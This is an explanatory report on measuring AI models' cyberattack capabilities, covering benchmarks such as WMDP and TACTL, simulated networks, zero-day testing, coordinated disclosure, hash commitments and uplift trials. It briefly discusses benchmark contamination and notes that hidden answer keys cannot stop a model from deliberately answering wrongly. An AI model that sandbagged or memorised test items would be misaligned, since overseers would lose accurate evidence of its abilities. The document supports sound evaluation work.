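Evaluators who see a score before deciding what would be worrying can nearly always find a reason why it is acceptable. Choosing the measure afterwards gives them similar freedom. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the flag appeared in the model's commands, their output or its own text. They also suggest measuring how long a task takes, how much expertise the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the task against many targets. These measures can lead to different conclusions, because a model may complete no more tasks than before but take half the time. Evaluators should name the main measure in advance, along with the number of attempts and the tools allowed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers equip their agents so differently that their CTF results are hard to compare.

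Before running its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores at which a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A group of senior staff then reviews all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests, so a high score leads to further investigation rather than an automatic conclusion.

Google's "alert thresholds" work in much the same way and are meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches one but Google judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risks are acceptable, the company may change the threshold. Changing it is sensible when a test was too easy, but a company could also do so to explain away an unwelcome result. Outsiders can judge which has happened only if the company publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

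OpenAI had to apply its own threshold in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company's 2025 rules define that level as finding and developing working zero-day exploits in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

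OpenAI had published the definition more than a year earlier, so outsiders could compare the decision with it. But "many" well-defended systems doesn't correspond to a specific test score, so experts still had to judge whether the results met that description. The definition may also change. Later that month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version of its rules.

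Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model develops exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built a new internal version. It had a good reason to do this, and the old score could not have gone any higher, but replacing a test after seeing the score would normally look suspicious. Evaluators can avoid the suspicion by writing down beforehand what they will do if a model solves nearly everything or turns out to have seen the answers.

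## Testing and publishing without attack material

After deciding what to measure, evaluators need a task that measures it without giving anyone a usable attack. A question-and-answer test can avoid attack material altogether because evaluators can leave anything dangerous out of the questions they write. Tests on real software inevitably involve attack material, so evaluators aim to keep any exploit inside the laboratory.

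### Questions about background knowledge

The obvious way to find out whether a model could help build a cyberweapon is to ask it for instructions. But the evaluators would then need correct instructions to mark the answer against, and publishing the test would publish those too. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, asked multiple-choice questions about nearby knowledge instead. The name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions cover biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. The researchers looked for three kinds of nearby knowledge:

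- Precursors are things a person would have to learn first. Working out how a program functions without its source code, for example, is a precursor to finding new flaws in it.
- Neighbours are topics that border on more sensitive ones. Questions about a single topic in chemistry can range from harmless to dangerous, so the researchers wrote questions near the boundary.
- Components are separate parts of something harmful. A cyberweapon needs one part that spreads it and another that does the damage, and a question about one part doesn't explain how to build the whole.

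At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed these immediately. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The cybersecurity questions, which include some very simple exploit-writing tasks, did not get this extra review, because most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry. Lawyers checked the whole set against US export rules.

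The original set had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. The version described in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, has 3,668 questions, 1,987 of them about cybersecurity. Anyone comparing scores from different years should check which version the testers used.

Li and colleagues point out that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a series of steps.

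They also checked whether scores on the harmless questions predicted scores on the dangerous ones. They privately gave two models the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive, and compared the scores with those on the public set. The scores were similar, both before and after the researchers trained the models to lose hazardous knowledge. This is good evidence that the public biology questions can stand in for more sensitive ones. The researchers did no such check for cybersecurity, and both sets were multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show that the questions predict what a model can do in an attack. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of attacking agents, cites results from another set of security tests, CAIBench, in which performance on isolated tasks did not reliably predict success in a whole operation.

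### Invented networks and simulated machines

To test whether a model can plan or use tools, evaluators need to give it something to attack. MITRE researchers Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024) invented their targets. In *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, they presented three tests that use made-up material in different ways.

The simplest test is a set of multiple-choice questions about an attack scenario. Software changes details in the questions, such as usernames and network addresses. According to Cyber Security News, this is meant to stop models from memorising the answers. It stops a model from repeating an address it saw in training, but the model may still recognise a familiar question with the names changed.

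The second test uses randomly generated records for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and permissions across an organisation. Real records would show an attacker which accounts to target. The researchers asked the model twelve questions that would interest an attacker, each in ordinary language. BloodHound, a tool that maps such networks, answered the same questions with standard database queries, and the researchers measured how much the two sets of answers overlapped. The answer key describes an organisation that doesn't exist, so publishing it would expose nobody. However, random records may lack the oddities of a real company, such as a permission that somebody granted years ago and forgot.

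The third is CyberLayer, the simulation that MITRE's researchers also used for OCCULT. A model types a command, and the software returns what a real network would display. Dotter told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE designed it to be "indistinguishable from a real terminal". CyberLayer offers more than 60 actions based on real tools and can generate networks of different sizes, with their own users, files and firewall rules. In one test, Kouremetis and colleagues counted how many actions each model needed to move from one simulated machine to another.

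The simulation involves no real machine, so a model can "break in" without a working exploit. It also records every event, which lets evaluators study a failed attempt in detail or estimate how visible the attack would have been to defenders. MITRE's licensing page for the software, *CyberLayer*, advertises "risk-free experimentation" at a fraction of the cost of virtual ranges or tests on live networks.

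However, a simulation contains only what its designers put in. *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (2023) warns that simulations may lose crucial details, so behaviour learned in them may not carry over to real systems. A model looks more dangerous than it is if the simulation lets a step succeed that would fail on a real machine, and less dangerous if the model tries a sensible method that the designers did not include. A simulated machine also doesn't run the real program it imitates, so a model can't find an unknown flaw in that program's code.

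Irregular uses real operating systems and applications in CyScenarioBench, but places them in invented organisations. Its staff work out what decisions and constraints the attackers faced in an actual incident, then build a new environment around those decisions. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how careful they are about security and may fall for a deceptive message. This lets Irregular test deception without deceiving real people. But the designers decide how gullible the employees are, so the score partly depends on that choice. Irregular acknowledges that its scenarios can't fully reproduce the complexity, defences and human behaviour of a real organisation.

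*Autonomous Adversary* describes a persistent trade-off between rigour and realism in tests of this kind. Its experiments use a working network of several machines with security software running. This setup includes many of the difficulties a simulation might leave out, but it also means the agent attacks real software, even if the network is cut off from the outside world.

### Old flaws

Evaluators who want to test a model on real software can use an old version with a flaw that its maintainers have since fixed. Amazon's security teams did this for *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, giving the model earlier versions of open-source projects to see whether it could find serious flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model write exploits for flaws in a version of Firefox that had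 all been fixed in the next version.

An exploit for an old flaw can still be attack material. People who have installed the fix are safe from it, but the many who update late may not be. Carlini and colleagues found that models could turn publicly known flaws that are not yet widely patched into exploits much faster than before. Amazon's testers also looked for ways around the patches, and if they had found one, it would have been a new flaw in up-to-date software.

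The other problem is that a score on known flaws can partly measure what the model has memorized. The maintainers' fix is often public, and security researchers may have published an explanation of how to use the flaw. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published explanations.

Testing on zero-days avoids this problem, because a flaw that nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days for this reason, and also because Mythos Preview was already solving most of the older tests. Maintainers benefit too, since they can fix the flaws the model finds. These tests give the best evidence of what a model can do, but they also produce the most dangerous material, because until maintainers fix a flaw, the evaluators hold details that attackers could use against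 anyone running the software.

### Grading by flag or changed state

Graders can confirm that an attack worked without reading it. In a CTF, a computer only has to check for the flag, which is how Amazon graded its forty public challenges.

A computer can also check whether something on the target has changed. For its FrontierCyber tests, Irregular gives the model current software or hardware and an objective that testers can verify, without planting a flaw or choosing the attack route in advance. In one task, the target was a text message on a phone, so a grader could check whether the message had changed.

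To test whether a model can find flaws in code, evaluators can run the program with a tool that detects memory errors. Carlini and colleagues used such a tool and graded some results on a five-step scale from a simple crash to full control of the program. The researchers had sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of flaws produced by an earlier Anthropic model, and all were genuine.

With automatic grading, fewer people need to handle an exploit, and evaluators who only want a score need not keep it. However, the score doesn't show how the model succeeded. The model may have reproduced a published solution, taken advantage of a mistake in the test or acted so conspicuously that any defender would have noticed. To rule these out, evaluators have to read at least some of the transcripts (the records of what the model wrote and did), which may contain the exploit.

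A clear objective also makes the test easier than a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators tell the model exactly what to look for, while an attacker often has to work out what is worth looking for.

### Who sees the transcripts

Outside review of a model doesn't always cover its cyber results. Amazon shared prompts and outputs with outside assessors before releasing Nova Premier. The assessors it names reviewed the tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on automated AI research, while Amazon's own security teams did the human testing for cyberattacks.

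Amazon also published descriptions of how the model had approached several practice puzzles. The puzzles were already public and did not involve anyone's live system, so describing them posed little danger. Readers could learn far more from the descriptions than from the scores, and would not otherwise have known that the content filters had affected the results.

Testers have to be more careful with flaws in software that people use. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* described several zero-days that OpenAI's model had found, but only in general terms, because some might still have been present in systems in use. One was in a widely used open-source database system, another in a common browser and a third in an up-to-date mobile device. The paper also described what an attacker could have done with each. Irregular omitted the product names and technical details, and said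 it was reporting all the flaws to the parties concerned.

Even without those details, readers can get some idea of how serious the flaws were, because Irregular explains that testers had turned off one of the browser's main protections. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it, so the result was not a complete takeover of the browser.

The rest of the evidence consists of totals, such as the 86 of 226 challenges that the model solved. Readers can use totals to compare models on the same test, and attackers can't learn anything useful from them. But outsiders can't tell from totals whether the solved challenges were the important ones or whether Irregular rated their difficulty sensibly, so they have to trust Irregular on both.

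### Telling the maintainers

Evaluators who find a new flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately, give them time to fix it, and publish the details later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Security researchers did this long before language models, but models have greatly increased the number of reports.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it gave these totals for the previous year:

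| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Human review is now the bottleneck. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw they receive, judge how serious it is and write a report. This keeps maintainers from sorting through false alarms, but it is slow, and Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and some of these may be false alarms.

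Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. This is not a final rate, because some reports were recent and Anthropic notes that fixes take a long time. Still, a laboratory that tests on real software may hold records of thousands of unfixed flaws for months. Anyone who stole those records would have a large collection of attack material.

Publishing too early would help attackers, but permanent secrecy would let a maintainer ignore the problem while users remained exposed. Anthropic therefore sets a deadline for publication. For the flaws in their April 2026 article, Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting them. The deadline can't guarantee that users will be safe by then, because many may not have installed a fix.

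### Committing to a finding with a hash

During the delay, an evaluator who claims to have found a serious flaw can offer little proof. A cryptographic hash lets the evaluator commit to the claim now and reveal the evidence later.

A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. Anyone can repeat the calculation on the same text and get the same string, but working backwards from the string to the text is impractical. A tiny change in the text produces a completely different string. For example, SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that starts with 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

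Suppose the judge of a village cake competition chooses the winner on Monday but will not announce it until Saturday. To prove later that the decision has not changed, the judge writes "Ana wins with the lemon cake", adds several random words, hashes the whole text and pins the hash to the noticeboard. On Saturday the judge reads out the text, including the random words, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash on the noticeboard. If the judge had switched the winner to Ben, the two would not match.

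The random words prevent guessing. Without them, a contestant could write the sentence once for each cake in the competition, hash each version and see which hash matches the one on the noticeboard. A detailed report of a software flaw is usually long and specific enough to make such guessing impractical.

Carlini and colleagues used the method in April 2026, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws found by then. They acknowledged that their vague descriptions made some claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of reports and exploits they already had. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document when the disclosure process ended.

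Until the document is published, a hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues point out that the hidden files could even be empty. A hash also can't show that a flaw is serious or that a model found it without help. After publication, other people can examine the flaw and confirm that the document existed when the hash appeared.

Anthropic has since extended this to a ledger of 7,349 findings, which it reveals in stages:

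- Before the maintainer has the report, the ledger gives only the hash and the date on which Anthropic says it committed to the finding.
- After the report, it adds the discovery date, the finding's status and any ratings of its severity.
- When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw.

The judge could cheat by posting a separate hash for every contestant and later revealing only the convenient one. The ledger makes this easier to notice because a withdrawn finding keeps its hash and Anthropic marks it as withdrawn. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or first published the hash. A sceptical reader can rely only on the date the hash became public.

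### Hiding an answer key with hashes

Evaluators can also use hashes to publish a test without its answers. Bricman (2023) proposes this in *Hashmarks* for subjects where a list of questions and correct answers would itself be a dangerous reference.

Several experts each write questions and hash the answers. A coordinator sends the questions to the other experts, who answer them independently and hash their own answers. If enough of the hashes match, the coordinator keeps the question, without ever seeing a readable answer. The coordinator then publishes the questions with their hashes. Anyone testing a model can hash its answers and count the matches.

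Two answers that mean the same thing but differ by a letter have different hashes, so each question needs one exact answer. The answer must also be hard to guess. Bricman gives the example of a yes-or-no question, which an attacker could solve by hashing both words.

Bricman deliberately makes the calculation slow. With the suggested settings, one hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. An attacker could still find the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question in at most four minutes. Trying 10,000 possible names would take about a week, or less than two hours with 100 cores. The method also mixes the question into each hash, so attackers can't reuse one precomputed table of answers for every question.

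Attackers could also ask a model for its best guesses and try the most likely ones first. Bricman accepts that slow hashing only increases the computation this takes. The aim is to make cracking the answers less attractive than finding the same information elsewhere.

Hashing the answers works for tests of short facts, such as the standard name of a chemical, but not for tests of whether a model can plan an attack or write an exploit, since there are many ways to do either. The questions must also be safe to publish, because only the answers are hidden. Hashing also can't prevent a model from deliberately giving wrong answers.

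### Private or public tests

Irregular keeps CyScenarioBench private so that its scenarios don't end up in training data. This also keeps the scenarios away from attackers who might practice on them. Irregular publishes a description of its method so that readers can judge the approach, though they can't judge the individual tasks.

Li and colleagues object that private tests hold back research on measuring and reducing misuse. They also argue that such tests tend to cover only a few specific routes to harm, so a good result is weak evidence about the others. Researchers can't check which routes a test misses if they haven't seen it. Bricman adds that forcing developers to submit to closed evaluations might slow their work and weaken trust.

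This disagreement became a public argument over Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted the model to about 50 organisations, so most researchers could not repeat the tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* argued that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews.

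Carlini and colleagues had reported the number themselves. In those 198 cases, the outside experts gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. That is a reasonable basis for an estimate if the reviewed cases are typical of the rest. Outsiders could not check whether they were, because Anthropic could not safely publish the full list.

The evidence has since improved. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94% as real flaws, which largely dispels the suspicion that most were false alarms. That figure doesn't show how many were severe, and Anthropic chose the firms and which findings they reviewed first. The 629 fixes are harder to dispute because the maintainers decided for themselves that a change was needed. Anthropic also considers fixes the more reliable measure, though a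 slow one.

A developer can also let a trusted outsider run separate private tests. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its own ranges, so the public did not have to rely only on Anthropic for evidence of the model's general ability. Readers still have to trust the institute, but it did not build the model.

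## Knowledge tests for models used as advisers

The simplest way to test a model as an adviser is to ask it questions with known answers, since bad advice is of little use to an attacker. A computer can ask a model thousands of questions and grade the answers in one session, without a practice network or human participants. MITRE's Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) and the cybersecurity part of WMDP both use this format.

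### Writing the questions

Both tests are based on what attackers do, because a random collection of security facts would reveal little about attacks. For TACTL, a specialist in simulated attacks wrote multiple-choice questions around a scenario. One scenario, which Kouremetis and colleagues presented in 2024, is about taking control of an organisation's network. Its questions cover all 14 steps in the ATT&CK catalogue and 46 of the techniques listed under them.

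Each question is about a technique, so evaluators can see which techniques models know well or badly. The models in the 2024 test answered 70% of the questions correctly on average. They did well on questions about gathering information on a victim's network and badly on questions about working out which permissions each group of users has. But each technique had only a few questions, so a poor result on any one technique may be due to chance.

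When TACTL's software changes names and addresses, it protects best against memorisation if the correct answer changes too. Otherwise, a model that remembers the right option can still choose it.

For WMDP, Li and colleagues divided an attack into four stages and added some background questions. The original version has 2,225 questions on cybersecurity:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 295 |
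| Reconnaissance | 21 |
| Finding flaws and preparing exploits | 1,455 |
| Exploitation | 272 |
| After exploitation | 182 |

Li and colleagues focused on finding flaws and preparing exploits because this is often the hardest part of an attack, and because much less skilled people can use an exploit once someone has packaged it. About three-quarters of these questions require the model to interpret material such as program code or recorded network traffic.

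This emphasis makes the overall score a poor measure of what a model knows about reconnaissance. A model that got all 21 reconnaissance questions wrong would lose less than one percentage point, yet reconnaissance was often a bottleneck in the attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues studied. Evaluators should therefore report a score for each stage.

The published screening rules were looser for cybersecurity than for biology and chemistry. The writers favoured offensive over defensive knowledge because they wanted researchers to use the test for "unlearning", which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Removing knowledge that defenders need would do harm. Researchers still use the cybersecurity questions for unlearning, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

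### Marking and the correction for guessing

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so Li and colleagues take whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most likely as its answer. Because the model doesn't write a reply, it can't refuse to answer.

In some tests, the model answers with a short label instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page describes a set of 5,483 items on threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. Depending on the item, the model names the type of weakness behind a reported flaw, rates the flaw's severity, or names the group responsible for an attack. Software can compare each answer with a stored one.

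A model that knows nothing will still get about 25% on a test with four options. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses the other 40. It will get about 10 of the guesses right, for a total of 70. To work back from the 70% to what the model knew, evaluators subtract the score expected from guessing and divide by the range that remains:

(0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60

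For a different number of options, 0.25 becomes one divided by that number, and 0.75 becomes one minus the result.

The correction can change how a result looks. Li and colleagues tested two openly available models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, before and after unlearning.

| Model | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 42.9% | 24% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 24.9% | 0% |
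| Yi-34B | 45.8% | 28% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 29.2% | 6% |

Zephyr-7B did no better than chance on the corrected scores, although the raw scores make it seem to have kept more than half of its knowledge.

The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses blindly among all the options. But a model may rule out two of the options and guess between the other two, which gives it a 50% chance of being right. Its corrected score will then be higher than the share of questions it can answer without guessing. The formula also doesn't suit questions with several correct options, where blind guessing succeeds less often. The formula never changes which of two models did better on the same test.

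### Questions about a particular network

An adviser also has to apply general knowledge to the attacker's actual target. MITRE's BloodHound Equivalency test, which uses invented Active Directory records, measures a small part of this skill. One of its twelve questions asks which groups the organisation's most important accounts belong to. The model has to process an average of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) per question.

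Kouremetis and colleagues treat the answers of the mapping tool BloodHound as correct and count how many entries the model's answer shares with them. If BloodHound listed ten accounts and the model named eight of those and five others, the count would be eight, but a person who relied on the model would waste time on five wrong accounts. Evaluators need to count the wrong entries as well, because a model could otherwise get full marks by listing everybody in the organisation.

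A model can't do better than BloodHound on this test, because BloodHound supplies the answer key. A high score would mean that a model could replace BloodHound for someone who doesn't know how to use it, but an attacker who already uses it would gain little from the model.

To help defenders, Nguyen and Vu, at Adelaide University, had a model translate each question into a database query, which software then ran, so the model didn't have to read all the records. They trained an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, on 2,768 examples made by rewording 346 pairs of questions and queries, then tested it on ten tasks across five invented networks. Training raised the share of queries in a valid format from 80% to 94%, but the share of correct answers only from 34% to 42%.

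More than half of the valid queries therefore gave a wrong answer. An expert might notice that something was missing from the results, but a beginner probably would not. Mixtral-8x7B dates from 2023, so current models may do much better. The comparison still shows why evaluators should check the answer itself and not just whether the query ran.

### Professional exams

Evaluators can use exams that people take to qualify for security jobs instead of writing new questions. For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected 437 questions from public websites where candidates share exam material. They removed duplicates, checked the answers by hand and corrected or dropped unclear questions. A model got a question right only if it selected every correct option and no wrong ones. For comparison with people, they used 80%, a typical pass mark.

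| Exam | Subject | Questions | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | General networking and security | 200 | The top models reached or passed 80% |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | Basic security of industrial systems | 43 | Many top models passed 80% |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Formal standards for industrial security | 53 | One model passed, with 81% |
| Fortinet NSE | Setting up one company's security products | 141 | The highest score was 62.4% |

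The models were good at general knowledge but struggled with the details of particular products and standards. Keppler and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from the web, which has plenty of general material but relatively little specialised material. An attacker asking about unusual equipment might also get weak answers, though these exams test the knowledge of people who run and protect systems, not attackers.

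The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results don't show what the best models of late 2026 know. Small differences in score also matter less than they seem to. The only model that passed the test of 53 questions about industrial standards got 43 right (81%), and it would have failed with 42.

Keppler and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to describe what made some questions harder than others. Its descriptions suggested that easy questions required simple facts, medium ones required applying a principle to a situation, and the hardest required specialised knowledge. When GPT-5 used these descriptions to sort new questions into the three groups, it scored 39.0% on average, only slightly better than the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

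### Saturated and leaked questions

In February 2025, Kouremetis and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, was the first they had seen answer more than 90% of TACTL's questions correctly. The result was a useful warning at the time, but it left TACTL little room to measure improvement, because a later model could be a far better adviser and score only a few points higher.

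Older tests of general security knowledge have the same problem. Keppler and colleagues found that the best models scored at or near 100% on two of them, MMLU Computer Security and CyberMetric80. A test is saturated when all the leading models score this high, because their scores are too close to show which model is better.

One remedy is to remove the easy questions. Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of their own test by dropping every question that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, which removed about half of the questions. The best models' scores fell slightly. The score of Ministral 3B, one of the three small models, fell from 62% to 18%, partly because the researchers had used its correct answers to decide which questions to drop.

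Removing questions also makes the results less precise. Only 14 questions remained from the Fortinet exam on industrial systems, so each was worth about seven percentage points. Removing the easy questions doesn't address leaks either, because the harder ones come from the same source.

Exam questions from public websites may have leaked, meaning that a model saw them with their answers during training. Keppler and colleagues don't republish the questions, partly for copyright reasons, but the originals were already online. If leaks alone explained the high scores, one might expect models to do well on all four exams, since all the questions came from such websites. The low Fortinet NSE scores suggest that the models had not simply memorised everything. However, the Cisco questions may have appeared on many more websites, so scores on them could still be inflated.

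Evaluators can check for memorisation by writing new questions on the same topics and comparing the scores. If the new questions are equally difficult, a large drop suggests that the model remembered the old ones. New questions also help keep the test up to date as security knowledge changes.

### Knowing an answer and helping someone use it

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator has already chosen the right question and listed the correct answer among the options. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may leave out a detail that the answer depends on. A good adviser would notice what was missing, ask about it, explain the answer at the right level and help if the first attempt failed. A model can get full marks on TACTL or WMDP without doing any of this.

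Evidence from human participants suggests that this gap is large. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the highest scorers in CyberCertBench, and both were also in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues. Yet Sperisen and colleagues note that participants with AI tools almost never succeeded at the harder challenges. Model refusals explain some of this, and the exams did not cover the same skills as the trial.

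A model that scores higher on security knowledge tests is not always better at hands-on tasks. Amazon's Nova Premier outscored its predecessor on knowledge tests but did no better in capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, although content filters may have lowered its CTF scores.

A test is closer to real advice when the model writes its own answers, but those answers are harder to mark. Experts are slow and expensive. CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, uses a second model instead, which may miss an error if both models lack the relevant information. Even accurate marking doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the answer.

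A low score is good evidence that a model doesn't know enough to advise an attacker on the topics tested, but evaluators first need to check that the model wasn't refusing, misreading the format or hiding what it knew. Li and colleagues checked for hidden knowledge in models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. They trained a simple program to find the correct answers in the models' internal calculations. It did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that most of the knowledge was no longer easy to recover.

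The conclusion applies only to the model as tested. A model that scores badly from memory might find the answer with a search engine. Li and colleagues also found that their method did not stop people who could download and retrain a model from teaching it the knowledge again. The method also made Zephyr-7B less useful to defenders, because the model lost much of its introductory knowledge of computer security along with the more dangerous material.

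A high score on a knowledge test rules out the argument that a model is safe because it knows too little to help. It can justify paying for a trial with people or a test with an agent. It can't show how much an attacker would gain, because the test doesn't involve attackers or compare the model's help with what they could have found elsewhere.

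## Controlled trials with people who have an AI assistant

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people, randomly give some of them access to the model, set everyone the same challenges, and compare how many people in each group finish and how long they take.

### How researchers run a trial

Researchers need participants whose skills resemble those of the attackers they are worried about. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revised account of their 16 interviews, that real attackers are not available to recruit. Students and professionals take their place, though they have different motives and constraints.

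The researchers then choose at random who gets the model. They can do this separately for novices and experts, so that most of the experts don't end up in one group by chance. Both groups have the same amount of time and work on practice machines with no connection to real systems. The researchers record who finishes, how far the others get and how long each step takes.

Without random assignment, the people who use AI may differ from those who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour contest in which about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. With more than a thousand teams, a gap of 27 percentage points is unlikely to be luck. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and people who bring a working agent may be more skilled or more committed than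 the average entrant, a bias that adding more teams would not remove.

### Meta's trial of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to measure uplift at Meta, which develops the Llama models. The participants were 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the other half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. They first spent an hour on a challenge from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, using search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot.

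With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack on average and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases of either challenge.

Everybody used the model second, so the novices may have done better because they had just had an hour of practice. A group that did both challenges without the model would have shown how much people improve through practice alone. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from the model. Wan and colleagues mention that some second sessions may have overlapped with participants' meetings, and that some people hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output.

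Researchers can also vary which challenge each person does with the model. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two programs did without seeing their source code. Each person had AI help on one program, chosen at random. The researchers matched the programs on standard measures of complexity, and people without AI scored about the same on both.

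Novices with AI understood the programs nearly twice as fast as novices without it, and about as fast as experts. Experts did not benefit significantly from AI. Most of the available models were from GPT-4o's generation. Understanding a program is also only one part of an attack.

A third design measures separately how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve a plan they already have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* had one group write plans without the model and another write them with it. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Comparing the first-day plans shows how much the model helps people starting from scratch, and comparing the third group's two versions shows how much it helps them revise. However, nobody revised a plan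 without the model, so some of the third group's improvement may have come from the extra day.

### The RAND trial of 2025–26

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial at RAND, an American research institute, between September 2025 and January 2026, and published the results in May 2026. The AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to find out how much models help attackers who are not experts. The 157 participants had eight hours. About half had access to AI tools, which they used as chatbots, and the rest did not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

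The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three chains, each representing an attack from start to finish.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

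Most of the estimated gains in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without helping equally with every later task. This help could lead more people to attempt attacks, but it would increase the number of successful attacks less if most of those people got stuck later.

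The speed figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, their slow times may have raised the AI group's average. The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction, because so few people finished that one or two fast ones could change the average. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting everyone and measuring what share of each group has finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

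Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed at least three follow-up messages.

### An invented example: difference, ratio and interval

Suppose a trial has 80 novices. Of the 40 with AI, 20 complete the challenge, compared with 13 of the 40 without it. Researchers can describe the uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

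Difference: 50% − 32.5% = 17.5 percentage points

Ratio: 50% / 32.5% = 1.54

The difference means that about 17 or 18 more people in every 100 succeed with AI. The ratio means that people with AI are 54% more likely to succeed. A ratio can sound alarming when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same ratio as one from 40% to 80%, but the first adds one successful attacker per hundred and the second adds forty. Readers need both success rates to tell these cases apart.

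Another 80 people would give a somewhat different result. To estimate how different, researchers calculate a standard error, which depends on the success rates and the size of each group:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.325 × 0.675 / 40) ≈ 0.108, or 10.8 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result:

17.5 ± 1.96 × 10.8 ≈ −4 to 39 percentage points

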